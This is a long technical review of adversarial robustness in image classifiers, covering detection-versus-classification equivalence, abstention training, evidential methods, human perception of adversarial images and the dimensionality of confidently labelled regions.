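Different groups developed the detector and the classifier, and neither used Tramèr's construction. The agreement is suggestive, but Tramèr warns against drawing strong conclusions from it. An inefficient classifier with a much better certificate would not be surprising, because with unlimited computing time one could certify any robust classifier by checking every point around each image.

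Robust classification has improved since 2021, which makes the comparison kinder to the old detectors. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, list 73.71% as the highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, up from 66.56% for the best model of 2021. (For the model in second place, they list 73.10%, where *VanillaBench* gives 75.28%.) The record for changes of Euclidean size 0.5 has gone from 82.32% to 84.97%, and for ImageNet at 4/255 it is 59.68%. Four of the claims in Tramèr's survey are still beyond these records, even though the records are for *smaller* changes than the implied classifiers would have to withstand:

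| Data | Detector's claim | Implied classifier | Current record at a smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 90% at 1.7 | 90% at 0.85 | 84.97% at 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, per value | 81% at 20/255 | 81% at 10/255 | 73.71% at 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10, per value | 80% at 26/255 | 80% at 13/255 | 73.71% at 8/255 |
| ImageNet, per value | 76% at 10/255 | 76% at 5/255 | 59.68% at 4/255 |

### How far the equivalence reaches

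The constructed classifier is impractical because its second step searches every image in a neighbourhood for one that a deep network accepts, which cannot be done both efficiently and reliably. One could therefore accept the theorem and still hold that detection is much easier than labelling in practice, when a computer has only a fraction of a second to process an image.

Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust by letting them compute for longer. The bottleneck seems to be data. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but it fails on new ones. For one artificial task, theorists have proved that robustness requires more examples, however much computing power is available. Tramèr's construction needs no additional examples, because it uses an already trained detector and changes only how each input is processed. A classifier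 built this way that beat the robustness record would be a remarkable discovery, even if it ran extremely slowly.

This is a sensible argument about plausibility, but it is not part of the theorem, and newer theory casts doubt on its premise. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025; revised and retitled October 2026) proves that a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than every defence that publishes a fixed model. The proof uses a specially built generative task and several cryptographic assumptions, so it doesn't show that longer computation would help with photographs, only that we can't dismiss the possibility in general.

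The first version of that work compared detection with mitigation, which means answering correctly despite the attack. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, describe a game between a defender and an attacker who both have limited computing power, and require that the defence do little harm on ordinary inputs. For classification, detection is possible exactly when mitigation is. For generative tasks, where many different outputs can be correct, they construct a case in which mitigation is possible but detection provably is not, again under cryptographic assumptions. In that case detection is harder than mitigation, contrary to the intuition behind the confidence reading.

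The theorem also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which some attacks lack. An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that the attacker can change as much as they like, such as a sticker on a road sign. Its size is usually the number of adjacent pixels it covers. A 5 × 5 patch in the top left corner of a CIFAR-10 image changes 25 pixels, and so does another in the bottom right. A single square patch that produced both changes would have to cover all 1,024 pixels, far more than the 50 that the triangle inequality would allow, so the proof fails for patches measured this way.

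*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) points out that a detector that only checks whether an input comes from the same source as the training data does not require labels, so it cannot be turned into a classifier by itself. This helps the confidence reading less than it might seem, because in practice the check would be attached to a classifier, and the theorem applies to the two together as a detector in Tramèr's sense. If the check held up under attack and the classifier was accurate on the inputs that passed it, the search would again produce a robust classifier.

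### What this means for the two readings

If a model behaved as the strong confidence reading predicts, rejecting its low-confidence inputs would make it a detector with low robust risk. Tramèr's construction could then recover the correct label of most images perturbed by up to half the distance the detector handles, by searching for a nearby image that the model classifies with high confidence. The model would therefore already contain the information needed to label most of these images correctly.

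If a network has learned the wrong thing about pandas, an uncertainty score computed from it cannot supply the information it lacks. Gal and Smith's theorem led to a similar conclusion, since their ideal model is useful only if it has the right invariances. Tramèr's argument reaches this conclusion without any assumptions about Bayesian inference, and it applies to every kind of detector, including models trained to abstain.

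The theorem does not favour the flaw reading's account of why networks fail, because it would hold equally well whether perturbations contained real evidence for the wrong class or were meaningless. It also works in both directions, so a supporter of the confidence reading can describe robust labelling as nothing more than good detection followed by a search. The theorem does rule out the simple fix of adding a reliable detector while leaving the network's knowledge of the classes unchanged.

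The theorem also doesn't rule out more limited detectors, which may still be useful. A detector that stops only attackers who don't know about it has a high robust risk, so the theorem implies nothing surprising about it.

### Detectors in 2026

Detectors remain attractive because they leave the classifier unchanged, whereas adversarial training tends to make it less accurate on ordinary images. According to *VanillaBench*, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in the 8/255 category are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on such images than ordinarily trained networks of the same or similar architecture. On ImageNet, the average gap is 8.5 points.

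How much a detector adds depends on which inputs it flags. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) gives a simple identity for a classifier and detector facing a set of attacked images, where either a correct label or a flag counts as success:

$$\text{system's success rate} = \text{classifier's accuracy} + \Pr(\text{flagged and mislabelled})$$

Suppose a classifier labels 70% of attacked images correctly, a detector flags 40% of the same images, and the system succeeds on an image if either happens. If the detector's flags are independent of the classifier's errors, the system succeeds on 82% of the images. If the detector flags only images that the classifier labels correctly, the system succeeds on 70%. An adaptive attacker pushes the success rate towards 70% by searching for images that are both mislabelled and unflagged.

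Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, wanted a guarantee that holds against every attack but avoids Tramèr's expensive search. They use the margin $q(x)$, the gap between a network's highest output and the next highest. If the network's outputs can change by at most $L$ times the Euclidean distance between two inputs, then every successful attack $\hat x$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ satisfies

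$$q(x) + q(\hat x) \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon$$

The attack has to erase the right class's lead and then build one for the wrong class, and the budget limits the total change. Suppose the right-hand side is 1 and the original image has a margin of 0.6. A successful attack can then have a margin of at most 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 accepts the original and rejects the attack. A classifier without a reject option would need a margin above 1 to guarantee that no attack succeeds. The reject option therefore halves the required margin, which is the same factor of two as before, but this time no search is needed.

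For ordinary networks, the provable values of $L$ are so large that a detector based on them would reject almost every input. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate $L$ near each input by adding their own perturbations to it. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every attack they tried, and the guarantee covered 62% to 82% of those rejections. But a user cannot tell whether the guarantee covers a given input, because that depends on the original image, which the user does not have.

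At distance 0.5, one of these detectors also rejected 93.6% of ordinary images. Adversarial training of the underlying network reduced this to 32.2%, which still limits the system's robust accuracy with detection to 67.8%. The best classifier that Croce and colleagues list gets 84.97% at the same distance and never rejects anything. That classifier is much larger and has no certificate, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. The detector became usable only after adversarial training had made the network itself more robust.

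The detector did much better on a large ImageNet network, where it caught every attack and rejected only 3.6% of ordinary images. But the distance there was only 0.1. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224-pixel photograph, shifts each pixel value by less than a tenth of one step on the 255-step scale.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, keep the original classifier and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The system rejects an input if the verifier gives the classifier's label too low a probability, and the thresholds are set to reject about 5% of ordinary images. The tests used perturbations of up to 8/255 and attacks that took the verifier into account. On CIFAR-10, 57% of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier. Detectors based on the classifier's confidence or internal features did far worse under attacks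 designed for them, which got through 97% to 100% of the time on three data sets.

These figures imply a robust accuracy with detection of at most about 42% on CIFAR-10, and an attacker free to choose the easiest wrong class could lower it further. Adversarially trained classifiers of about the same size reach up to 58.5% in RobustBench without rejecting any images, although they label fewer ordinary images correctly. The verifier also failed to generalise to another kind of attack. About 96% of attacks with a Euclidean limit of 3.0 got through on CIFAR-10.

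The verifier worked only when the system was trained to give attacked images their original labels. In one comparison, Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed only this adversarial training, and the chance that the system would score a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one fell from 82% to 1%.

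## Training a network to abstain, and whether abstaining is enough

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier failed once they stopped training the system to give attacked images their original labels. If adversarial examples are a failure of confidence estimation, the network should instead learn to be unsure about perturbed images, so that its user can discard its answers on them.

### Target labels that fade

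Stutz and colleagues call their version of this confidence-calibrated adversarial training. Half of each training batch consists of ordinary images with their usual labels. The other half consists of images that an attack has changed to raise the network's confidence in a wrong class. Ordinary adversarial training would teach the network to give these images their original labels with full confidence. Here, the target is a mixture of the original label and an even spread over all $K$ classes:

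$$\tilde y = \lambda(\delta)\,\text{onehot}(y) + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \Big(1-\min\Big(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\Big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

The term $\text{onehot}(y)$ gives the true class a probability of 100%. Stutz and colleagues set $\rho$ to 10, so the target probability for the true class falls quickly as the change grows. With ten classes, it is 41% when the change is a tenth of the perturbation budget, 15% at a quarter, and about 10% from half the budget onwards.

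The idea is that low confidence extends to new inputs more sensibly than high confidence does. Ordinary adversarial training trains a network to give a confident label up to the edge of the perturbation budget but doesn't constrain its output beyond that, and attackers often succeed just outside. Probability spread evenly across the labels can extend to any input, whereas a confident "cat" prediction extended far enough in every direction would eventually cover pictures of dogs.

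Fading targets should also reduce accuracy less than adversarial training does. Suppose that 70% of the data lie at one point and 30% at another point exactly $\varepsilon$ away, with a different label. Adversarial training then uses contradictory confident labels, and its best solution gets the 30% wrong. Stutz and colleagues prove that their method labels both points correctly if $\lambda(\varepsilon)$ is below 3/7, and their formula sets it to zero.

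They tested the method with seven attacks and up to 84 runs per image, and used the most confident mistake from any run. The table compares it with adversarial training on the same mix of ordinary and attacked images. Both networks could abstain, with a confidence threshold that rejected up to 1% of correctly labelled ordinary images. The figures are error rates on inputs that pass the threshold, except in the last row, which gives the share of noise images accepted. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

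| Attack | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, fading targets | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, fading targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training, up to 0.03 per value | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Up to 0.06 per value | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Euclidean size up to 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Free changes to a three-pixel border | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |
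| Random noise, perturbed to raise confidence | 86.3% | 0.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The last row is the best result for the confidence reading. The network was not trained on noise, yet no attack made it confident about a noise image. By contrast, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, took the adversarially trained networks that Mądry and colleagues had published and adjusted random noise for 100 steps. For every digit and every CIFAR-10 class, this produced an image that a network assigned to that class with 100% confidence.

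The method succeeds only partly on perturbed photographs, which are a harder test. The error rate of 92.4% on CIFAR-10 at twice the training budget is especially disappointing, because fading targets were supposed to help with exactly such changes. The method did reduce ordinary accuracy less than adversarial training did. Without a threshold, it mislabelled 10.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training and 8.3% for ordinary training.

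The true error rates may also be higher. On SVHN, the best single run against the network with fading targets reached an error rate of 23.6%, while all runs together reached 39.1%. For the adversarially trained network, one run alone reached 52.1%, and all runs together reached 56.0%. When separate runs keep producing new mistakes, more runs would probably produce others.

### Refusals that a tiny change can force

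Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, re-evaluated the method on MNIST and found that for 99.30% of the test digits, a change of 0.02 or less per pixel was enough to make the network abstain. The original measure hides this problem. The network did well by the usual standards: it rejected only 1.82% of ordinary digits, and its robust accuracy with detection was 75.50% for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel.

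The fading confidence target explains much of the network's tendency to refuse slightly perturbed images. With the training budget of 0.3 that Stutz and colleagues used for MNIST, the target confidence has already fallen to 55% at a distance of 0.02, which is about five of the 255 steps in an image file. The network is doing roughly what it was trained to do, and a measure that counts every refusal of a perturbed image as a success cannot show the drawback of refusing images this close to the original.

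Chen and colleagues therefore attach a cost to each refusal. It is highest for an unaltered image and falls as the change grows, either in one step or gradually. They also prove that a classifier can limit both mistakes and forced refusals. Take a classifier for two classes that labels an image correctly under every change of up to 6/255, and let it abstain on any input within 2/255 of its border. It then has two guarantees for that image:

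- After a change of less than 4/255, the input is still more than 2/255 from the border, so the classifier gives the correct label.
- After a change of up to 8/255, it never gives the wrong label. An accepted wrong answer would have to lie more than 2/255 beyond the border, which would put the border less than 6/255 from the original image.

If the classifier abstained within 4/255 of its border instead, it would need to be robust only to changes of 4/255 to rule out wrong labels at 8/255. This is the factor of two that Tramèr found for detectors. But an image that only just met this condition would lie next to the region of refusals, so almost any change could make the classifier refuse it. To resist forced refusals, a network has to label more perturbed images correctly, so better abstention requires more robust classification.

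Chen and colleagues' defence, built on this idea, reduced the combined penalty for mistakes and refusals on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods, when each defence faced attacks designed for it.

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, a 2021 paper, raises another objection to fading targets. Training controls the probability of the true class, but at test time the user sees the largest probability. When the network misclassifies an image, these probabilities belong to different classes, and training may not have taught the network to lower the largest one.

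### How confident adversarially trained networks are

Ordinary adversarial training does not teach a network to have low confidence on adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a network trained this way made far fewer mistakes on perturbed digits, but its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was 81.4%, so a confidence threshold would have failed to reject many of them.

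*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures. The adversarially trained networks were less confident in general, and especially when they were wrong. Under projected gradient descent attacks, the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were often more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, while the confidence of the adversarially trained networks still separated right answers from wrong ones.

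This advantage mostly disappeared under an attack that makes random changes until the label flips, where confidence scores were about equally useful for detecting mistakes in both groups. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that adversarial training has overfitted to gradient attacks.

They also report an average calibration error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for the ordinary networks and 0.19 for the others. The first figure is hard to accept, because ordinary CIFAR-10 networks usually label about 95% of images correctly, and an overconfident network with that accuracy can have a calibration error of at most about 0.05 by the usual definition. The comparison of confidence in right and wrong answers does not depend on this figure.

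Neither attack in that study searched for confident mistakes, but the attacks of Stutz and colleagues did. Against their attacks, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in the table above had an error rate of 62.7% even with a threshold, compared with 100% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network's lower confidence helped, but not enough for a user to rely on it.

Confidence can also mislead people who measure robustness. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that some training methods make models look robust by making them extremely over- or underconfident. Dividing all the logits by one well-chosen number does not change the predicted labels, but it significantly lowered the measured robustness of the overconfident models. This correction worked less well for underconfident models, so evaluators have reason to be careful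 with methods that lower confidence on purpose.

### Evidential adversarial training

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, train robustness and uncertainty together. Their network outputs an amount of evidence $e_c \ge 0$ for each class instead of a probability. Adding one to each amount gives the parameters $\alpha_c$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. The average probability of class $c$ is

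$$\bar\pi_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_c \alpha_c$$

With ten classes and no evidence, every class gets an average probability of 10%. With 90 units of evidence for "cat" and none for any other class, "cat" gets 91%. If "dog" also has 90 units, the two get 48% each. The network abstains when the entropy of these averages is too high.

The loss for an image with true class $y$ has three terms:

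$$-\log\frac{\alpha_y}{S} \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1)\big] \;+\; \beta\, D\big(\log\alpha,\ \log\alpha^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

The first term rewards evidence for the true class on ordinary images. The second penalises evidence for the other classes, because $\tilde\alpha$ leaves out the evidence for the true class. The third measures how far an attack can move the evidence. During training, an attacker looks for the perturbation that makes $D$ largest, and the network learns to keep $D$ small.

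Despite its name, the method is nearly the opposite of training with fading targets. It teaches the network to respond to a perturbed image as it did to the original, rather than to doubt the perturbed image. The entropy score also cannot distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence. An image with no evidence for any class and an image with 1,000 units of evidence for every class both get a probability of 10% for each class, and therefore the same score.

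To measure how well uncertainty ranks mistakes, Sournac and colleagues sort the inputs from most to least certain and accept a growing share of them. At each step they record the fraction of all inputs that are both accepted and mislabelled. The average of these fractions is called AUGRC, and lower is better. For a network with error rate $e$, even a perfect ranking scores $e^2/2$, because every input accepted after all the correctly labelled ones is a mistake.

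The next table shows how large CIFAR-10 networks trained with basic data augmentation perform under AutoAttack at 8/255. TRADES is a version of adversarial training that rewards similar outputs for the original and perturbed images. IKL-AT is a refinement from 2024, and EV-AT is the evidential method.

| Training | Robust accuracy | AUGRC under attack | Lowest possible at that accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
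| Adversarial training | 51.63% | 12.32 | 11.70 | 0.62 |
| TRADES | 52.92% | 12.82 | 11.08 | 1.74 |
| IKL-AT | 56.18% | 11.27 | 9.60 | 1.67 |
| EV-AT | 55.38% | 10.70 | 9.95 | 0.75 |

Sournac and colleagues argue that gains in robust accuracy can come with a worse ranking of uncertainty. TRADES, for example, was more accurate under attack than plain adversarial training but had a worse score. IKL-AT had a better score than plain adversarial training, but only because it made fewer mistakes. It ranked its mistakes worse, as measured by the gap between its score and the lowest possible score. The evidential network made fewer mistakes than plain adversarial training and ranked them about as well. It was also the most accurate of the four on unaltered images, at 88.16%.

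With a different augmentation method, three strong earlier defences could answer only 18% to 26% of attacked images if the user accepted errors in 5% of the answers.

These results may support the confidence reading less than they appear to. When Sournac and colleagues removed the third term, average accuracy over ordinary and attacked images fell from 71.5% to 20.1%. When they replaced the evidential terms with the ordinary loss, accuracy fell only to 69.6%, though the average AUGRC rose from 6.67 to 7.88. Most of the robustness therefore comes from making the network respond consistently to perturbed images, while the evidential terms mainly improve the ranking.

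The evaluation also leaves out the attack that matters most here, one that targets the network's label and its uncertainty together. AutoAttack looks for any wrong label, whether or not the network is confident in it. When it fails, it normally returns the original image, which makes right and wrong answers easier to tell apart. Feng and colleagues found that uncertainty scores that looked good under simple attacks collapsed under a two-stage attack on both label and uncertainty. The evidential network's ranking is promising but unproven until someone tests it against such an attack.

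### What a refusal costs

Abstaining on every perturbed image would still not be enough for Goodfellow. In 2015 he conceded that abstaining does less harm than giving a wrong label, but he called it "not a satisfying solution". People can still recognize the panda in a perturbed photo, so the correct answer is available and "don't know" is a mistake. An attacker such as a spammer would also still gain something from messages that the filter refuses to classify.

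How much the attacker gains depends on what happens to refused inputs and who supplied them. If a spam filter delivers the messages it refuses to classify, the spammer succeeds. If it holds them for a person to check, the spammer gains little, although the recipient may have to wait for some legitimate mail. An automated passport gate can similarly send a traveller to an officer when it is unsure, which leaves a traveller who altered the photograph worse off.

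Abstaining may not be enough when the attacker interferes with someone else's input. Chen and colleagues describe a self-driving car that rejects an altered speed-limit sign. Rejecting the sign may be safer than reading the wrong number, but it may be unclear how the car should react, and a person may need to step in. The attacker here wants to disrupt the service, and succeeds by making the car abstain. The MNIST network that abstained after a change of 0.02 would be easy to disable this way.

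Human review also has limited capacity. Suppose a service handles 100,000 images a day, abstains on 1% of them, and has enough staff to check 2,000. An attacker who forces another 1,000 abstentions uses up the spare capacity, and after that the service has to delay flagged images or accept some of them unchecked. Review is therefore most convincing where inputs are few, mistakes are serious and a delay does little harm, as with a medical scan that a radiologist can read the same afternoon.

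*ATRO* (2020), a method for adversarial training with a reject option, assigns a penalty of 1 to a mistake and a penalty $c$ between 0 and 1/2 to a refusal. If the confidence is accurate, abstaining whenever it is below $1-c$ minimizes the expected penalty. The threshold of 0.9 that Gal and Smith suggest makes sense if the penalty for a refusal is a tenth of that for a mistake. At $c=0$ the network could reject every input without penalty. With two classes and $c$ at 1/2 or more, abstaining would never reduce the expected penalty.

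The calculation gives every refusal the same penalty, but Goodfellow objects that some refusals are worse than others. Refusing a picture that any person could label gives up an answer that a better network could have provided, whereas refusing an image that nobody could identify does not. His argument therefore depends on what people see in adversarial examples.

### Whether people are fooled too

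Goodfellow thought that people are immune to this kind of mistake, and he later co-wrote two of the main studies that tested this.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern that cut visual processing short. Participants chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The perturbations changed each pixel value by up to 32 of 255 steps. They fooled ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. People could see the changes, but with unlimited time they generally still gave the original label.

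As a control, Elsayed and colleagues added the same perturbation upside down. In the cat-and-dog task, 22 of 35 participants made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment, with an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher than in the control. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong labels, such as cat and dog for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the attacker's class more often than chance.

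The short exposure makes the result harder to interpret. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) distinguishes hard images from adversarial examples, and almost any image is hard when shown for 63 milliseconds. The perturbations may also simply hide useful details. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog task without a time limit, people mislabelled 13.5% of the perturbed images and 8.9% of the controls.

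Their later experiments avoided both problems. In each of three experiments, about 390 people looked at two versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In one experiment the photograph might show an omelette, with one version perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards a different class. Changes ranged from 2 to 16 steps out of 255. On average, people chose the version that the networks favoured 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

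The effect was reliable even at two steps, but tiny. In the experiment with two target classes, people's choices matched the attack 52% of the time at that size, while those of a network not used to create the images matched it 85.3% of the time. Participants also made few mistakes when they only had to name the object. People seem to be slightly sensitive to the patterns that dominate a network's answer, which fits the view that the patterns carry real information. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that perturbations from several kinds of attack contain features people can recognise, though nobody designed them in.

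Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess a network's label. In the first of eight experiments, 200 participants saw fooling images and chose between the network's label and a random one, picking the network's 74% of the time. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance would predict, and with perturbed digits 89% did.

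Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) pointed out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that those last percentages count people, not answers. A participant who matched the network on 2 of 48 images counted as agreeing with it, and by this measure even 45% of blindfolded participants would agree. On average, about 10% of answers matched the network's when there were 48 labels, where chance is 2%, and 16% matched for the digits, where chance is 11%. When Dujmović and colleagues offered four labels that all suited the colours and shapes in a fooling image, agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The network had more than 99% confidence in its label for the same images. So people can often guess what misled a network, but they do not perceive the images as it does.

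Goodfellow's claim holds up reasonably well until we consider perturbations made with adversarially trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people animal pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine categories. The perturbations had a Euclidean size of up to 30, which is about 20 steps per value if spread evenly. Random perturbations of that size did not affect people's answers, and those computed with an ordinary network hardly did.

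About 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal when the changes were computed using an adversarially trained network. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. People needed changes about twice as large as the networks did, but they made the same kinds of mistakes.

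Whether these are mistakes is debatable. The changes are far larger than the usual budgets, and if most people see a bird where there was a dog, the picture may have become a picture of a bird. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports the same problem in standard robustness tests, where images that fool state-of-the-art robust networks often fool people too, so the label used to score the network is no longer the one people would give. Part of the best networks' remaining error is then due to incorrect labels in the test.

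Abstaining can be the right response to such images. If half of all viewers see a frog and half a turtle, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and a good network should report it. But the altered panda differs from the original by less than one step out of 255 in every pixel value, and people easily recognise it, so a network that abstains on it has failed to recognise something people can.

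## How much of the input space a network labels with confidence

An attack normally starts from a photograph and searches nearby images. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues asked more broadly which images, anywhere in image space, a network confidently assigns to a given class. They answered entirely in terms of confidence, yet concluded that the network's perception is wrong.

They call the set of such images the network's perceptual manifold for the class. For a class $c$ and images with $D$ values, it is

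$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

The cat set contains every input the network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence, whether it is a photograph of a cat or a square of static.

Salvatore and colleagues sampled this set because nobody can list its members. For each sample, they started from an image of random values and repeatedly changed it in the direction that raises the probability of the class, resetting any value that left the range from 0 to 1. They stopped as soon as the probability passed 90%. They used up to a million samples per class.

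### Two ways to count dimensions

The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over the directions of image space. If $\lambda_j$ is their variance along the $j$-th principal direction, it is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Three directions with equal variance and no variance elsewhere give 3. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give only 1.4, because one direction dominates.

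The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates how many numbers it takes to locate a point within the set. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest sample by the distance to the nearest. In a set with $d$ dimensions, this ratio exceeds $m$ with probability $m^{-d}$, so it exceeds 1.1 for 83% of samples in two dimensions and 15% in twenty. The estimate comes out too low when there are many dimensions and too few samples, and Salvatore and colleagues treat it as a lower bound.

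They also tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that uses cosine similarity to score how well an image matches a piece of text. Here the set contains every image that scores at least 0.6.

| Model | Values per image | Participation ratio, confident set | Participation ratio, photographs | Two-neighbour estimate, confident set | Two-neighbour estimate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
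| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | – | – |
| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 | about 150 | about 24 |

When CLIP was given a string of meaningless letters instead of "a photo of a bedroom", the dimensions were practically the same. The samples looked like noise in both cases.

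Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. On this view, a network labels as cats exponentially many images that no person would. This would also explain adversarial examples, because if the images labeled as cats fill nearly all of image space, every photograph of a dog is close to one of them.

If that explanation is right, more robust networks should have smaller confident sets. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained them to lower it. The ImageNet networks followed the same trend. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% had participation ratios between 1,397 for dogs and 3,016 for frogs, and its samples looked like noise. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the ratio was 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and some of the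 samples were recognisable pictures of those animals, even though the search had started from pure noise.

### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues modelled the confident set as a solid ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, placed at random in the $D$-dimensional cube of images. Two random points in the cube differ by $1/6$ in squared distance per value, on average, which makes 512 for CIFAR-10. To reach the ellipsoid from a random point, one has to cover the $D-d$ directions in which it has no extent, plus whatever part of the remaining distance lies beyond its radius $R$:

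$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{dist}^2\big] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big(0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big)^2$$

In their figures, the squared distance falls from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for those with all 3,072. They found a similar trend in real networks, where the squared distance covered by the search fell from around 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets to almost zero for the highest-dimensional ones.

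The model makes the trend plausible but explains less than it seems to. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a squared distance of only 3, so even a squared distance of 50 is far beyond the usual perturbation limit. A set can also have high dimension and still be far from most points. A ball of radius 1 with all 3,072 dimensions is so small that its squared distance from a typical random point is about 468.

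The formula also gives little reason to expect much from reducing the dimension further. If the ellipsoid is wide enough for the second term to vanish, the squared distance is 470 for 250 dimensions and 509 for 20. By this measure, the most robust networks are already almost as far from random images as a set with the dimension of natural photographs would be, yet attacks still fool them on more than a quarter of test images.

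### Dimensions of the starting noise

The figures for ordinary networks may reflect the sampling more than the set. Uniform noise has the same variance in every direction, so its true participation ratio equals the input dimension $D$, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10 images. With $N$ samples, the formula gives about $DN/(D+N)$. For a million noise images, that is 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 131,000 at ImageNet size, almost exactly the values that Salvatore and colleagues report for ordinary networks.

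The same is true of the other measure, the two-neighbour estimate. For a million images of pure noise, an approximate calculation puts it at about 470 at CIFAR-10 size and 3,500 at ImageNet size, close to the 500 and 3,450 in the table.

The likely reason is that an ordinary network becomes confident about a noise image after so small a change that the sample is still practically the original noise. This is a serious defect, but it shows only that the set passes close to noise images, not that it has 3,060 dimensions. A one-dimensional curve winding through the whole cube could also pass close to many noise images and have a participation ratio near 3,072.

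Dimension and distance are not independent tests of the theory, because a sample that has hardly moved keeps the spread of the noise it started from. The measured dimension can fall only if the search moves samples far. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement for one class, trucks, starting from photographs of other things instead of noise. These distances were slightly shorter than those from noise, but the two correlated strongly across the networks. The researchers report no such check for dimension.

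### A fixed threshold for networks with different confidence

An ordinary network usually meets a 90% confidence threshold, but an adversarially trained one rarely does, even on a photograph it labels correctly.

This could shrink the robust networks' confident sets even if what they have learned is no different. For example, halving both logits of a two-class network leaves every label, and therefore robust accuracy, unchanged. But an input now reaches 90% confidence only if the original network gave it at least 98.8%, so the confident set is smaller and the search has to go further to find it.

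The paper has no control for this. On ImageNet the researchers lowered the threshold to 80%, which is still above the usual confidence of robust networks. For two of the CIFAR-10 networks, the search failed to produce a usable sample of one class (dogs for one network and horses for the other), which hints at a problem. A fairer comparison would give each network its own threshold, as Stutz and colleagues did for rejection. This could be the network's median confidence on correctly labelled photographs.

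The threshold is probably not the whole explanation. The network with 43% robust accuracy was also adversarially trained and was most likely underconfident, but its sets still had up to 3,016 dimensions. A high threshold also cannot by itself explain how static became a recognisable deer.

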